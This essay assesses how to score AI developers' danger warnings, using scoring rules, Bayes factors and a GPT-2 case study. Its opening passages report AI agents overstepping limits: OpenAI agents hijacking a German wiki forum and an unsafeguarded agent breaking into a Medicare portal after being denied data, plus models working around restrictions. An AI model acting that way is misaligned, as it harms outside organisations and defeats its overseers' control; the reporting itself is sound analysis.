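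The published cases are also only part of the total. By September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), though one incident may involve several organisations. According to MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026), the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum only because Reuters reported it. CTech reports that OpenAI acknowledges there is no standard for what companies should disclose.

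Underreporting makes warnings look less accurate than they were and hides harms that nobody warned of. Selective publicity can have the opposite effect, because a company that wants regulation has a reason to publicise incidents that support its case. Threat reports on human misuse are also incomplete, because a company can report only the abuse it detects. The sample entry therefore records who supplied the outcome evidence and when it became public.

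### One record, four hit rates

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids several of these problems. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, its writers grade every prediction in its original wording and publish a reason for each verdict. They can't overlook failed predictions, because they wrote the list before the outcomes were known. But they choose which predictions to make and grade their own work, and they advise readers to treat the partial verdicts "with appropriate suspicion".

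Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were counted as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as failures. The hit rate depends on how the partials are scored.

| Treatment of partials | All 69 forecasts | The ten from 2024 | The ten from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 48% | 50% | 20% |
| Give half credit | 57% | 60% | 45% |
| Leave out | 59% | 63% | 40% |
| Count as hits | 67% | 70% | 70% |

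The overall rate changes by 19 points depending on how partials are counted, with every verdict unchanged. The years 2024 and 2025 look equally good if partials count as hits, but 2024 looks two and a half times as good if they count as failures. Either choice is honest. One forecast rated partial said that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue and would affect the 2026 election results. The State of AI Report found only that it had become a campaign issue. Someone interested in the politics might call that a hit, but someone who had bet on the results would not.

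Danger warnings will produce even more partial verdicts than these forecasts, because many are followed by an outcome at a lower level than the speaker described. A registry should therefore publish the number of each verdict so that readers can apply their own rule for scoring partial ones, and it should state the rule behind any single percentage it reports.

### Harms without a prior warning

All of these lists start from predictions, so they can include false alarms (warnings not followed by the predicted event) but not misses (harms that happened without a prior warning). A developer's score therefore doesn't suffer when it fails to warn of a harm. Suppose one developer issues ten warnings, five of which come true, and no other harm occurs. Another issues two warnings, both of which come true, but eight other harms occur without warning. The second developer has a hit rate of 100 percent,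 compared with 50 percent for the first, but it warned of only two of the ten harms that occurred, while the first warned of all five. Anyone deciding how much to rely on developers for notice of danger needs both the hit rate and the share of harms that were preceded by a warning.

To find misses, the compiler works backwards from a list of harms that someone else drew up, dating each event and searching the documents published before that date. The compiler must decide in advance how specific a warning has to be and whose warnings count. Deaths linked to companion chatbots show why both decisions matter.

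In March 2023 the widow of a Belgian man alleged that he had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on the app Chai for six weeks. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in April 2025. Their case is ongoing, so a registry should record the causal link as alleged.

The risk categories in OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, none of which deals directly with harm to a distressed user. Researchers at DeepMind gave a milder warning in 2021 about people relying unsafely on chatbots that seemed human. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o discussed emotional reliance in August 2024, but in connection with users' relationships, not suicide. By April 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.5 in simulated conversations about self-harm,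 where 93.7 percent of its messages complied with policy, down from 97.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Those tests can't count as a warning of Adam Raine's death because they came a year after it.

OpenAI gave a vague warning about emotional reliance eight months before the Raine case. Based on these documents, the case is a miss for OpenAI if a warning has to mention death or serious injury, but not if emotional reliance is enough. The Belgian case is harder to assign, because Chai is not a frontier developer and the companies in the registry did not make its app. It belongs on the list as a harm from the technology, but it shouldn't count against any of the companies in the registry.

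The date of the Medicare breach is much better documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12 and emailed the responsible agency on September 10. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The breach's outcome level is the low end of harm done.

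OpenAI had warned about agents in general for years. In the 2023 OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that agents "create risks of harm" and gave the example of an assistant that buys a plane ticket to Japan when asked to get cheesecake ingredients. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, for an early agent that used a web browser, mentioned mistakes that would be hard to reverse. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent*, Altman warned of unpredictable risks at that agent's launch. None of these warnings included a deadline or a likelihood, and almost any accident involving an agent would fit them.

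A closer match came in March 2026, when OpenAI published results from monitoring its own coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia's summary, one finding was that models can be too willing to work around restrictions when pursuing a user's goal. That describes the behaviour in the Medicare case quite well, but not its consequence, a break-in at an outside organisation.

The GPT-5.5 card followed on April 23, eight weeks before the breach. In it, OpenAI reported that the model sometimes ignored users' constraints or acted when the user had only asked a question. But OpenAI rated only 0.01 percent of sampled agent actions at the second-highest severity level and none at the highest, and took this as evidence of "a low propensity for severe misalignment in internal deployment". Even 0.01 percent would be many incidents for a company whose later review covered billions of runs, although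 the sample came from coding work and OpenAI has not tied the Medicare agent to GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* stated more plainly that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent. NeuralTrust dates the card to June 26, a week after the breach. The cut-off for warnings has to be the date of the event, because anyone who counted warnings published before September, when the Australian government learned of the incident, would include the card and might credit OpenAI with foresight.

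So OpenAI had warned of the behaviour, but these documents contain no warning that one of its own agents would break into a government system during routine research. The breach is a miss if the warning must name the harm, and a vaguely anticipated event otherwise. A list of danger warnings would also leave out the April card's "low propensity for severe misalignment", because it is a reassurance. Reassurances can turn out to be wrong too, and a registry that records them can distinguish a developer that said nothing about a harm from one that told people not to expect it.

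## Scoring the forecasts, and what a missing catastrophe shows

Suppose a developer gave each of ten dangers a 10 percent chance and one of them happened. The developer would have judged the odds well, yet its hit rate would be only 10 percent. Measuring that judgement requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number.

### Two scores that favour honest odds

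Weather forecasters met this problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could end up "playing the system", writing down whatever would score well instead of what they expected. He proposed a score that they could not play. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the formula for the Brier score is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. Brier himself added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2. They are twice as large as those from the one-term version above, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives for yes-or-no events.

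The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Statisticians trace it to I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952), which suggested a way to encourage accurate probability estimates. Written as a penalty, it is −ln(p) if an event forecast with probability p happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both scores.

Forecasters get their best expected result on either score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster privately believes the chance is q but states p. The expected Brier score is

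q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes a danger has a 10 percent chance expects a score of 0.09 for saying so. Saying 80 percent to get attention raises the expected score to 0.58, and saying zero to avoid looking alarmist raises it to 0.10. The logarithmic penalty also has its lowest expected value at p = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper.

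Some natural-looking rules don't reward forecasters for stating what they believe. If a checker scored the unsquared gap between the forecast p and the outcome y, a forecaster who believed the risk was 10 percent would do best by stating zero, and nobody would have a reason to report a small risk. Calling a forecast right if it fell on the correct side of 50 percent is no better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that such a rule can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the line, so 10 percent and 0.1 percent get the same mark.

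Gneiting and Raftery used 16,015 records of air-pressure forecasts from the Pacific Northwest to show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. The forecasting system was overconfident, with errors about 1.55 times as large as its spread implied. They widened or narrowed the spread and checked which setting scored best under each rule. Under four proper rules, the best spread was between 1.6 and 2.4 times the original. Under two improper rules, it was only 5 percent and 2 percent of the original, which amounts to claiming near certainty.

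The two proper scores differ most on rare disasters. If a catastrophe happens, a sceptic who gave it one chance in a thousand gets a Brier score of 0.998, and one who gave it one in a million gets almost exactly 1. Their logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 13.8. The logarithmic score is therefore better suited to catastrophes, where the difference between those two forecasts matters a great deal. But one surprise can dominate a forecaster's average, and anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

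### Skill against a base rate

A score means little without something to compare it with. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts that averaged 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone with no skill who wrote 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42. The skill score is

1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score)

which here is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number.

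The reference is usually a base rate, or how often such events happen. AI catastrophes have no such record, so a checker could use the rate for a wider class, such as cyberattacks of any kind that cause more than $1 billion of damage. The checker has to choose the class before looking at the outcomes because the choice changes the result. Even then, skill is almost uninformative for a single rare event. With a reference of 0.1 percent, a forecaster who said 10 percent gets a skill of about minus 10,000 if nothing happens and plus 0.19 if the disaster happens.

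Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally not proper, although for the Brier skill score the gain from misreporting one's beliefs shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. They add that scores can be compared directly only when they cover the same set of situations. A company's score for forecasting cyberattacks therefore can't be compared directly with a sceptic's score for forecasting biological attacks.

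Brier's paper is also relevant to warners who habitually exaggerate. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, when the forecasters put the chance at 80 percent or more, it rained only about half the time. But it rained more often when they gave higher odds, so a listener could have scaled their numbers down and still learned something. A developer's exaggerated warnings could be useful in the same way if it exaggerates consistently.

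### What one quiet period is worth

Suppose a warner gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance within three years, a sceptic gives it 0.1 percent, and none occurs in that time. The sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 99.9 percent and the warner 90 percent, so the Bayes factor is 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11 in the sceptic's favour.

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the rule for using this number:

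new odds = Bayes factor × old odds

An observer who began with even odds between the two views now gives the sceptic's view a 53 percent probability of being the better one (odds of 1.11 to 1). An observer who started at 90 percent moves to 91. Three years without a catastrophe have changed few people's minds, which is reasonable because they are only weak evidence for the sceptic's view.

The result is very different if the warner claimed the event was likely. The table keeps the sceptic's forecast at 0.1 percent and starts from even odds.

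| Warner's stated chance | Factor for the sceptic if nothing happens | Observer's new probability for the sceptic | Factor for the warner if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 53% | 100 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 67% | 500 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 83% | 800 |
| 95% | 20 | 95% | 950 |

Kass and Raftery describe a Bayes factor below 3.2 as "not worth more than a bare mention", one from 3.2 to 10 as substantial, and one from 10 to 100 as strong. On that scale, the absence of a catastrophe is substantial evidence against someone who gave it an 80 percent chance, but barely any evidence against someone who gave it 10 percent.

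Weak evidence adds up. Ten independent periods without a catastrophe, each with a forecast risk of 10 percent, combine to a factor of about 2.8 in the sceptic's favour. This raises an observer's probability that the sceptic is right from 50 to 74 percent. Passing a factor of 3.2 would take 12 such periods, and passing 10 would take 23. A single catastrophe gives a factor of 100 the other way, enough to cancel about 44 periods without one.

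The logarithmic score leads to the same result. After a quiet period the warner's penalty is 0.105 and the sceptic's is 0.001, and the difference, 0.104, is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, 1.11. Adding up each forecaster's logarithmic scores and comparing the totals is therefore equivalent to the Bayes calculation. Gneiting and Raftery credit Good with noticing this link, and he called the logarithm of the Bayes factor the "weight of evidence".

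So critics who point out that the predicted disasters haven't come have a strong case against anyone who called them probable, but a weak one against anyone who called them a serious but minority risk. If "substantial risk" meant 5 to 50 percent, a quiet period favours the sceptic by a Bayes factor of between about 1.05 and 2. It is also very little evidence that the sceptic is right, because a Bayes factor only compares two views, and someone who said 3 percent would have done almost as well as the sceptic.

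### Repeated claims and moving deadlines

Multiplying factors works only when the outcomes are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the next. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) sets the same condition for multiplying a forecaster's probabilities. Danger warnings often don't meet it. If ten executives warn of the same attack in the same three years, their warnings count as one forecast, and three years without the attack give a factor of 1.11, not 2.8.

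Overlapping windows are easier to miss. If someone says "10 percent within three years" in January 2024, and repeats it in January 2025 and January 2026, the forecasts cover five years in total, not nine. If the risk is the same every year, five quiet years give a factor of 1.19. A checker who treated the statements as three separate tests would get 1.37.

Different dangers may also depend on a common cause. Suppose the warner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that models are good enough to enable serious attacks and that, if they are, each of ten kinds of attack has a 50 percent chance of happening. Each attack still has a 10 percent chance, as before, but the warner now thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that none of the ten will happen. If none does, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.2.

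The general rule, which Gneiting and Raftery take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is to score outcomes in order, comparing each with the probability the forecaster gave it based on everything that had already happened. Under the same rule, if a speaker extends a deadline, the checker still scores the original forecast at its original deadline and tests the new forecast only on the added time.

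Suppose a speaker says in January 2023 that there is an 80 percent chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2025. None happens, and in January 2026 the speaker says there is an 80 percent chance of one by the end of 2028. If none happens by then either, the two forecasts together gave six years without a catastrophe only a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2), and the sceptic's factor is about 25.

Speakers often move a forecast's deadline before it arrives. If this speaker had switched in January 2025 to 80 percent by the end of 2027, the checker would use the old forecast for 2023 and 2024 and the new one from 2025 onwards, so that no year counts twice. With a steady risk inside each window, five years without the catastrophe would favour the sceptic by a factor of about 15. The first forecast would still get a Brier score of 0.64 at the end of 2025.

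Repeatedly moving a forecast's window forward doesn't prove bad faith. If the risk is 10 percent in any three years, an honest forecaster will say "10 percent in the next three years" today and say it again after three years without a catastrophe. Four such windows without a catastrophe, twelve years in all, would favour a sceptic's forecast of almost no risk over the 10 percent forecast by a factor of only 1.5. If the forecaster had said 80 percent each time, the factor would be more than 600.

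A forecaster who gives a spread of possible dates is easier to score. The continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend for quantities such as temperature, adds up the Brier scores for "by this date" over every possible date. If the forecaster named a single date, the score equals the size of the error, so a forecast is penalized much less when the event arrives one year late than when it arrives ten years late.

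### What can happen short of a disaster

Waiting for a disaster is a slow way to find out whether the warner or the sceptic is right. They usually disagree about earlier steps too, and those disagreements can be settled sooner. Suppose both accept that a disaster would require measured uplift, then a serious attempt at misuse, then success on a large scale. The warner gives these steps probabilities of 70, 50 and 30 percent, which multiply to 10.5 percent. The sceptic gives them 20, 10 and 5 percent, which multiply to 0.1 percent. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the original disagreement almost exactly.

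| State of affairs at the deadline | Warner's probability | Sceptic's probability | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | 30% | 80% | 2.7 for the sceptic |
| Uplift, no serious attempt | 35% | 18% | 1.9 for the warner |
| Uplift and a serious attempt that fails | 24.5% | 1.9% | 13 for the warner |
| Disaster | 10.5% | 0.1% | 105 for the warner |

No catastrophe happens in any of the first three rows, so a checker who looked only for disasters would favour the sceptic by the same factor of about 1.1 in each. Checking the steps would show that the second row leans towards the warner and the third strongly favours the warner.

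This works only where the two people gave different odds for the step in question. Suppose a sceptic has always accepted that models can pass tests of dangerous capabilities, and doubts only that criminals would get much help from them. When another model passes such a test, the factor is 1, because both sides expected it. If nobody has run a controlled trial, the lack of measured uplift is not evidence for either side, and the checker should leave the row blank instead of crediting the sceptic. A strong showing on the early steps should improve the observer's opinion of the warner's judgement, but it does not make a forecast of disaster true.

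### Warnings that prevent what they forecast

All this arithmetic assumes that announcing a forecast doesn't change the outcome, but warnings often do. A self-defeating warning leads people to prevent the event it forecast. According to *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015), the sociologist Robert K. Merton included public predictions in his 1936 list of reasons why actions have unexpected consequences. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would defeat themselves.

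The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that traffic predictions can be self-negating, presumably because drivers avoid roads they expect to be jammed. A doctor who predicts an illness in time to prevent it hopes the prediction will turn out wrong, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that acting on predictions in this way can make a good model look worse.

Perdomo and colleagues formalized the problem in 2020 as performative prediction. They let the world depend on the forecast, where ordinary statistics treats it as fixed, and they judge a forecaster by its average error in the world that its own predictions bring about.

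Suppose a catastrophe has a 30 percent chance if nobody warns of it, and people take more precautions the higher the published risk, so that publishing a risk of p lowers the real chance to 0.30 − 0.5p. A forecaster who publishes 30 percent cuts the real chance to 15 percent and looks alarmist. A forecaster who publishes 20 percent cuts it only to 20 percent, so that forecast is exactly right, but it leaves the catastrophe more likely than the first forecast does.

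Economists proved in the 1950s that such a self-consistent forecast exists as long as the real chance changes smoothly with the published one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can find such forecasts efficiently, even without knowing in advance how people will react. He also proved that they can be poor, matching the outcomes perfectly while explaining none of the variation in them. A good record therefore isn't enough to show that a forecaster understood the danger.

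Warnings can also help cause the harm they describe. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both self-fulfilling predictions and predictions that make themselves inaccurate. A developer that advertises how its model could help criminals might attract some of them to it.

Someone checking a public warning can rarely see what would have happened without it. The 2020 framework leaves that case out, according to *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), which compares outcomes with and without software that advises people on decisions.

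### "It was prevented"

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, whoever warned of it can say that the warning worked. Critics object that this makes the claim unfalsifiable, and the Bayes calculation partly supports them. Someone who thinks the danger was real but people prevented it and someone who thinks it was never real would both have expected three years without a catastrophe. The Bayes factor between these views is 1, so the quiet years can't show that the precautions worked.

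The sceptic also gets less credit for a quiet period if the developer added safeguards. If the warner put the risk at 80 percent without safeguards and 10 percent with them, the quiet period favours the sceptic by a factor of 1.11 instead of 5. Voiding a conditional warning when its condition isn't met follows the same logic.

The objection can be answered because prevention leaves traces and a mistaken alarm mostly doesn't. Suppose a thorough search has an 80 percent chance of finding good evidence of prevention if people really did prevent the danger, and a 10 percent chance of finding misleading evidence if the danger was never real. Finding evidence then favours prevention by a factor of 8, and finding none favours a mistaken alarm by a factor of 4.5. The claim that a danger was prevented can therefore be tested, as long as its supporters say beforehand what the search should find.

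The best evidence would come from people or systems that faced the same danger without the precaution, such as companies that ignored a security warning. If they are harmed and the protected group is not, the precaution probably worked. If neither group is harmed, the warning was probably too strong or its date too early. The comparison is never perfect. Attackers may move from protected targets to unprotected ones, which makes the precaution look more effective than it was for society as a whole, and organisations that ignore warnings tend to differ in other ways.

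A developer can report that its filters blocked thousands of dangerous requests, but most may have come from testers, students or curious people. The count's significance depends on whether anyone making the requests had the intent and means to go further, and whether the refusal stopped them. A count that outside investigators have examined is much stronger evidence than a company's own total.

Near misses show that a danger was real without showing that the precaution worked. If an attacker gets past a model's safeguards and then fails because of a faulty component or an alert guard, that is good evidence for the warning, as in the third row of the table above. But the developer can't credit its safeguards, because they didn't stop the attacker.

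Deterrence is the hardest case for this reply, because people who never tried, expecting to fail, leave no log and no failed attack. Someone who warned of the danger can fairly point to them, but the argument weakens if a comparable model without safeguards was freely available throughout, since those people could have used that one instead.

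## The GPT-2 misuse warning of 2019

The GPT-2 warning of February 14, 2019, is unusually well documented. OpenAI gave its reasons at the start, reported on the model three more times within nine months, and let outside researchers study the versions it was holding back.

### What OpenAI wrote

The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It could continue an opening sentence in a matching style for a page or more. OpenAI estimated that it did this acceptably about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and acknowledged errors such as describing fires burning under water. The version OpenAI released that day was about 8 percent of that size.

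The passage on misuse starts from "large, general language models" and their possible effects on society. OpenAI first listed helpful things that people could make with "systems like GPT-2", such as writing assistants and better speech recognition. It then wrote, "We can also imagine the application of these models for malicious purposes", and named four:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
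- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

OpenAI gave none of the four a deadline or a probability, and "we can also imagine" commits it to very little. It was just as tentative about withholding the model, calling the decision an experiment and writing that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter.

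### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The word "dangerous" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, but the press quickly introduced it. On February 15, The Independent published Cockburn's (2019) *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. The article quotes several sentences from OpenAI, but none describes GPT-2 as too dangerous to release.

Other editors then repeated the paraphrase as OpenAI's own statement. In August, the headline of IFLScience's *The Creators of This Fake News Generator* attributed it to the creators. In November, Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous* repeated a headline from The Verge that did the same. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later called this kind of headline overwrought and compared it with what OpenAI had written.

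OpenAI had helped cause the confusion. According to The Next Web, OpenAI explained that it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not be sure it wasn't, and that it was mainly concerned about text generators in general. But half of its email to journalists was about GPT-2 and the other half was about the ethics of releasing AI systems, which made the two topics easy to confuse. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, was open about the strategy on the day of the announcement. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he compared OpenAI to a lawnmower maker that opens its press campaign by announcing that the mower leaks oil. He hoped that telling reporters about a neglected risk would lead to a better discussion.

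### Nine months of staged release

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions of the model over time. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile it collected evidence on how convincing the text was, how easily software could detect it, and whether anyone was misusing it.

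Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested how convincing GPT-2's articles were. In their first experiment, which OpenAI reported in August, 72 percent of one group of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, to imitate what a propagandist would do, so the 72 percent applies to GPT-2's output after human selection.

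The researchers then repeated the test without an editor. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, an OpenAI technical report (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the procedure. Three versions of GPT-2 each wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a newspaper report about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

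| Version | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The difference in credibility scores between the two largest versions was not statistically significant. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public and the full model seemed only slightly more credible. That is a reasonable argument about the added risk, but the scores are hardly reassuring about either version. No reader suggested that a machine had written the story, although many complained that they could not follow its logic and one objected to its mention of two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

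Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether GPT-2 could write propaganda by training it further on four sets of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts. Each resulting model produced new text broadly consistent with the ideology of its training texts. Solaiman and colleagues also cite other researchers who trained the smallest GPT-2 model to write convincing fake Yelp and Amazon reviews.

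OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95 percent of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9 percent or better. If one post in a hundred were machine-written and the detector classified 95 percent of each kind correctly, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 written by people. About five in six flagged posts would be false positives.

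OpenAI's staff looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They saw people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but nobody writing the code to do it. They attributed the discussion to the press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

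That finding has two limits. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring forums detects amateurs much more easily than state-backed groups, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI also published the finding on the day it released the full model, so the finding covers only the smaller versions and other people's copies.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Shevlane's Oxford thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on interviews with AI researchers, describes two Brown University graduates who put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online that month, using free computing from Google. A team at the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that such models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2.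 For about the last two months before that release, anyone could download a comparable text generator, so OpenAI's withholding can't explain the lack of misuse in that period.

### The four uses, scored for GPT-2 and for later models

The warning has no deadline, so the strict verdict on all four uses is "cannot be scored". A checker who wants a firmer verdict has to choose the dates. For GPT-2 itself, November 2019, when OpenAI finished its review, is a fair date. A later one would add little, because better models soon replaced GPT-2. Willison notes in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that by then anyone could train a model of its class for around $20, and that much larger models were openly available.

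For later models of the same kind, the date used here is March 2026, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, last updated its count of sites written by AI. OpenAI warned that people would use the models in these ways but gave no figure for the damage, so each claim is met if people at least attempted the misuse it described.

The evidence on news sites is the most extensive. *The Rise of AI-Generated News Websites*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that NewsGuard found 49 sites in April 2023 that appeared to be written entirely or mostly by AI. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, put the number at 3,006 in March 2026, in 16 languages. NewsGuard said the total had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

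Part of that growth comes from better searching. In 2023 the analysts looked for stock phrases that chatbots leave behind, but by 2026 they were using detection software and checking its results by hand. A site is counted if AI writes much of its content without significant human oversight, it looks like an ordinary news site, and it does not disclose the AI, even if nothing it publishes is false. Many of these sites exist to earn advertising money, although Sadeghi and colleagues say that they are often where false claims start. A group of 167 sites with ties to Russia more closely matches OpenAI's "misleading news articles". The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* reports that they posed as local media and spread AI-written disinformation about the war in Ukraine.

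The best figures on spam come from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that language models were writing at least 51 percent of the spam in its data as of April 2025. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, describes this as the first academic measurement of its kind. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, thought the result was nothing to worry about as long as the spam remained text, according to Shein (2025) in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. Spammers were using the models partly to polish their wording and to produce several versions of the same message, which makes spam easier to write but not necessarily more harmful.

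Phishing is more worrying. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, researchers had a language model tailor emails to each person using information from web searches. People clicked on these almost three times as often as on generic phishing emails, whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. The experiment measured a benefit to attackers, though it came from tailoring messages to thousands of people, which few criminals could do by hand.

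Nobody seems to have a good count of AI-assisted impersonation. The nearest evidence is on business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender typically poses as a colleague or supplier. Hao and colleagues estimated that language models wrote about 14 percent of these emails in their data. The fraudsters used models while impersonating people, but they can do much of the impersonating with a fake name and address, so this evidence only partly supports the claim.

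The evidence on faked posts is too weak for a verdict. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025), a survey of the field, repeats an estimate by the detection company Originality.ai that the share of Google reviews written by AI was rising steeply and could reach 30 percent in 2025. The 30 percent figure was a projection, and a review written by AI is not necessarily fake, since a customer may use a chatbot to describe a real meal. The estimate also covers reviews, not social media posts, and does not measure abuse.

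| Use OpenAI listed | GPT-2 itself, to November 2019 | Later models of its kind, to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading news | Ability shown in tests. Not borne out | Attempted misuse. Borne out |
| Impersonation | No known case. Not borne out | Attempted misuse, in email fraud. Partly borne out |
| Abusive or faked posts | Ability shown in tests. Not borne out | No reliable count. Left blank |
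| Spam and phishing | Online discussion only. Not borne out | Attempted misuse, and measured uplift for phishing. Borne out |

The same list of four uses therefore fails completely if "these models" means GPT-2 and does fairly well if it means the technology.

### Which reading the wording supports

Critics who treat GPT-2 as a false alarm read the warning as a claim about that model. The announcement partly supports this reading, because OpenAI released a small version and withheld the largest, which makes sense as a safety measure only if the largest carried more risk. In May OpenAI wrote that the misuse risk of the medium-sized version was "substantially lower than that of 1.5B". In November Solaiman and colleagues conceded that threats from less skilled people were "not as immediate as we previously thought", so OpenAI had evidently expected some of them sooner.

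OpenAI wrote that it could imagine misuse of GPT-2 and that it was unsure about its decision, so critics go too far when they say it predicted harm and was wrong. They can fairly say that it overestimated how soon amateurs would take up the tool, as OpenAI admitted within nine months.

Defenders say that OpenAI was warning about language models in general, and OpenAI's wording supports this. It explained the withholding by citing concerns about "large language models being used to generate deceptive, biased ...", and wrote that it expected such concerns to grow over time. The same senior member of OpenAI also told Shevlane in an interview that withholding was partly "a symbolic thing", meant to change how the field published its work before more powerful models arrived.

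But a warning with no deadline about a whole technology could hardly have failed. Spammers will probably try any tool that writes cheaply, and few of OpenAI's opponents in 2019 would have denied that. Several of them argued instead that GPT-2's text was too unreliable to be useful to criminals, and events supported them. Both sides could have expected AI-written spam by 2025, so its arrival gives a Bayes factor close to 1 between them and earns OpenAI little credit for foresight.

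OpenAI made a more testable claim in November 2019, when it wrote that text generators would be more likely to be misused "if their outputs become more reliable and coherent". Solaiman and colleagues added that an easy public interface for producing text in bulk would let unskilled people misuse the models, though they could not say when one would appear. OpenAI later built such an interface for GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. These statements have no dates either, but they predict that misuse would grow as the models improved and became easier to use. The counts of news sites and spam are consistent with that prediction.

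Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on it in a 2024 essay that Willison quotes. He argued that well-founded forecasts of AI harms eventually come true, but wrote that "we have a poor record" of judging when the harms will occur, on what scale and how severely. He thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses such forecasts to justify policy now.

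## Election misuse warnings and the 2024 election year

In 2023 and early 2024, AI companies warned that people might use their models to deceive voters in 2024, when as many as two billion people were due to vote. Unlike OpenAI's 2019 list of misuses, which had no deadline, these warnings applied to a particular year. They could mean that people would try to deceive voters with AI-generated fakes, that the fakes would reach many voters, or that the fakes would change an election result. The evidence differs a great deal between these claims.

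### What the companies said

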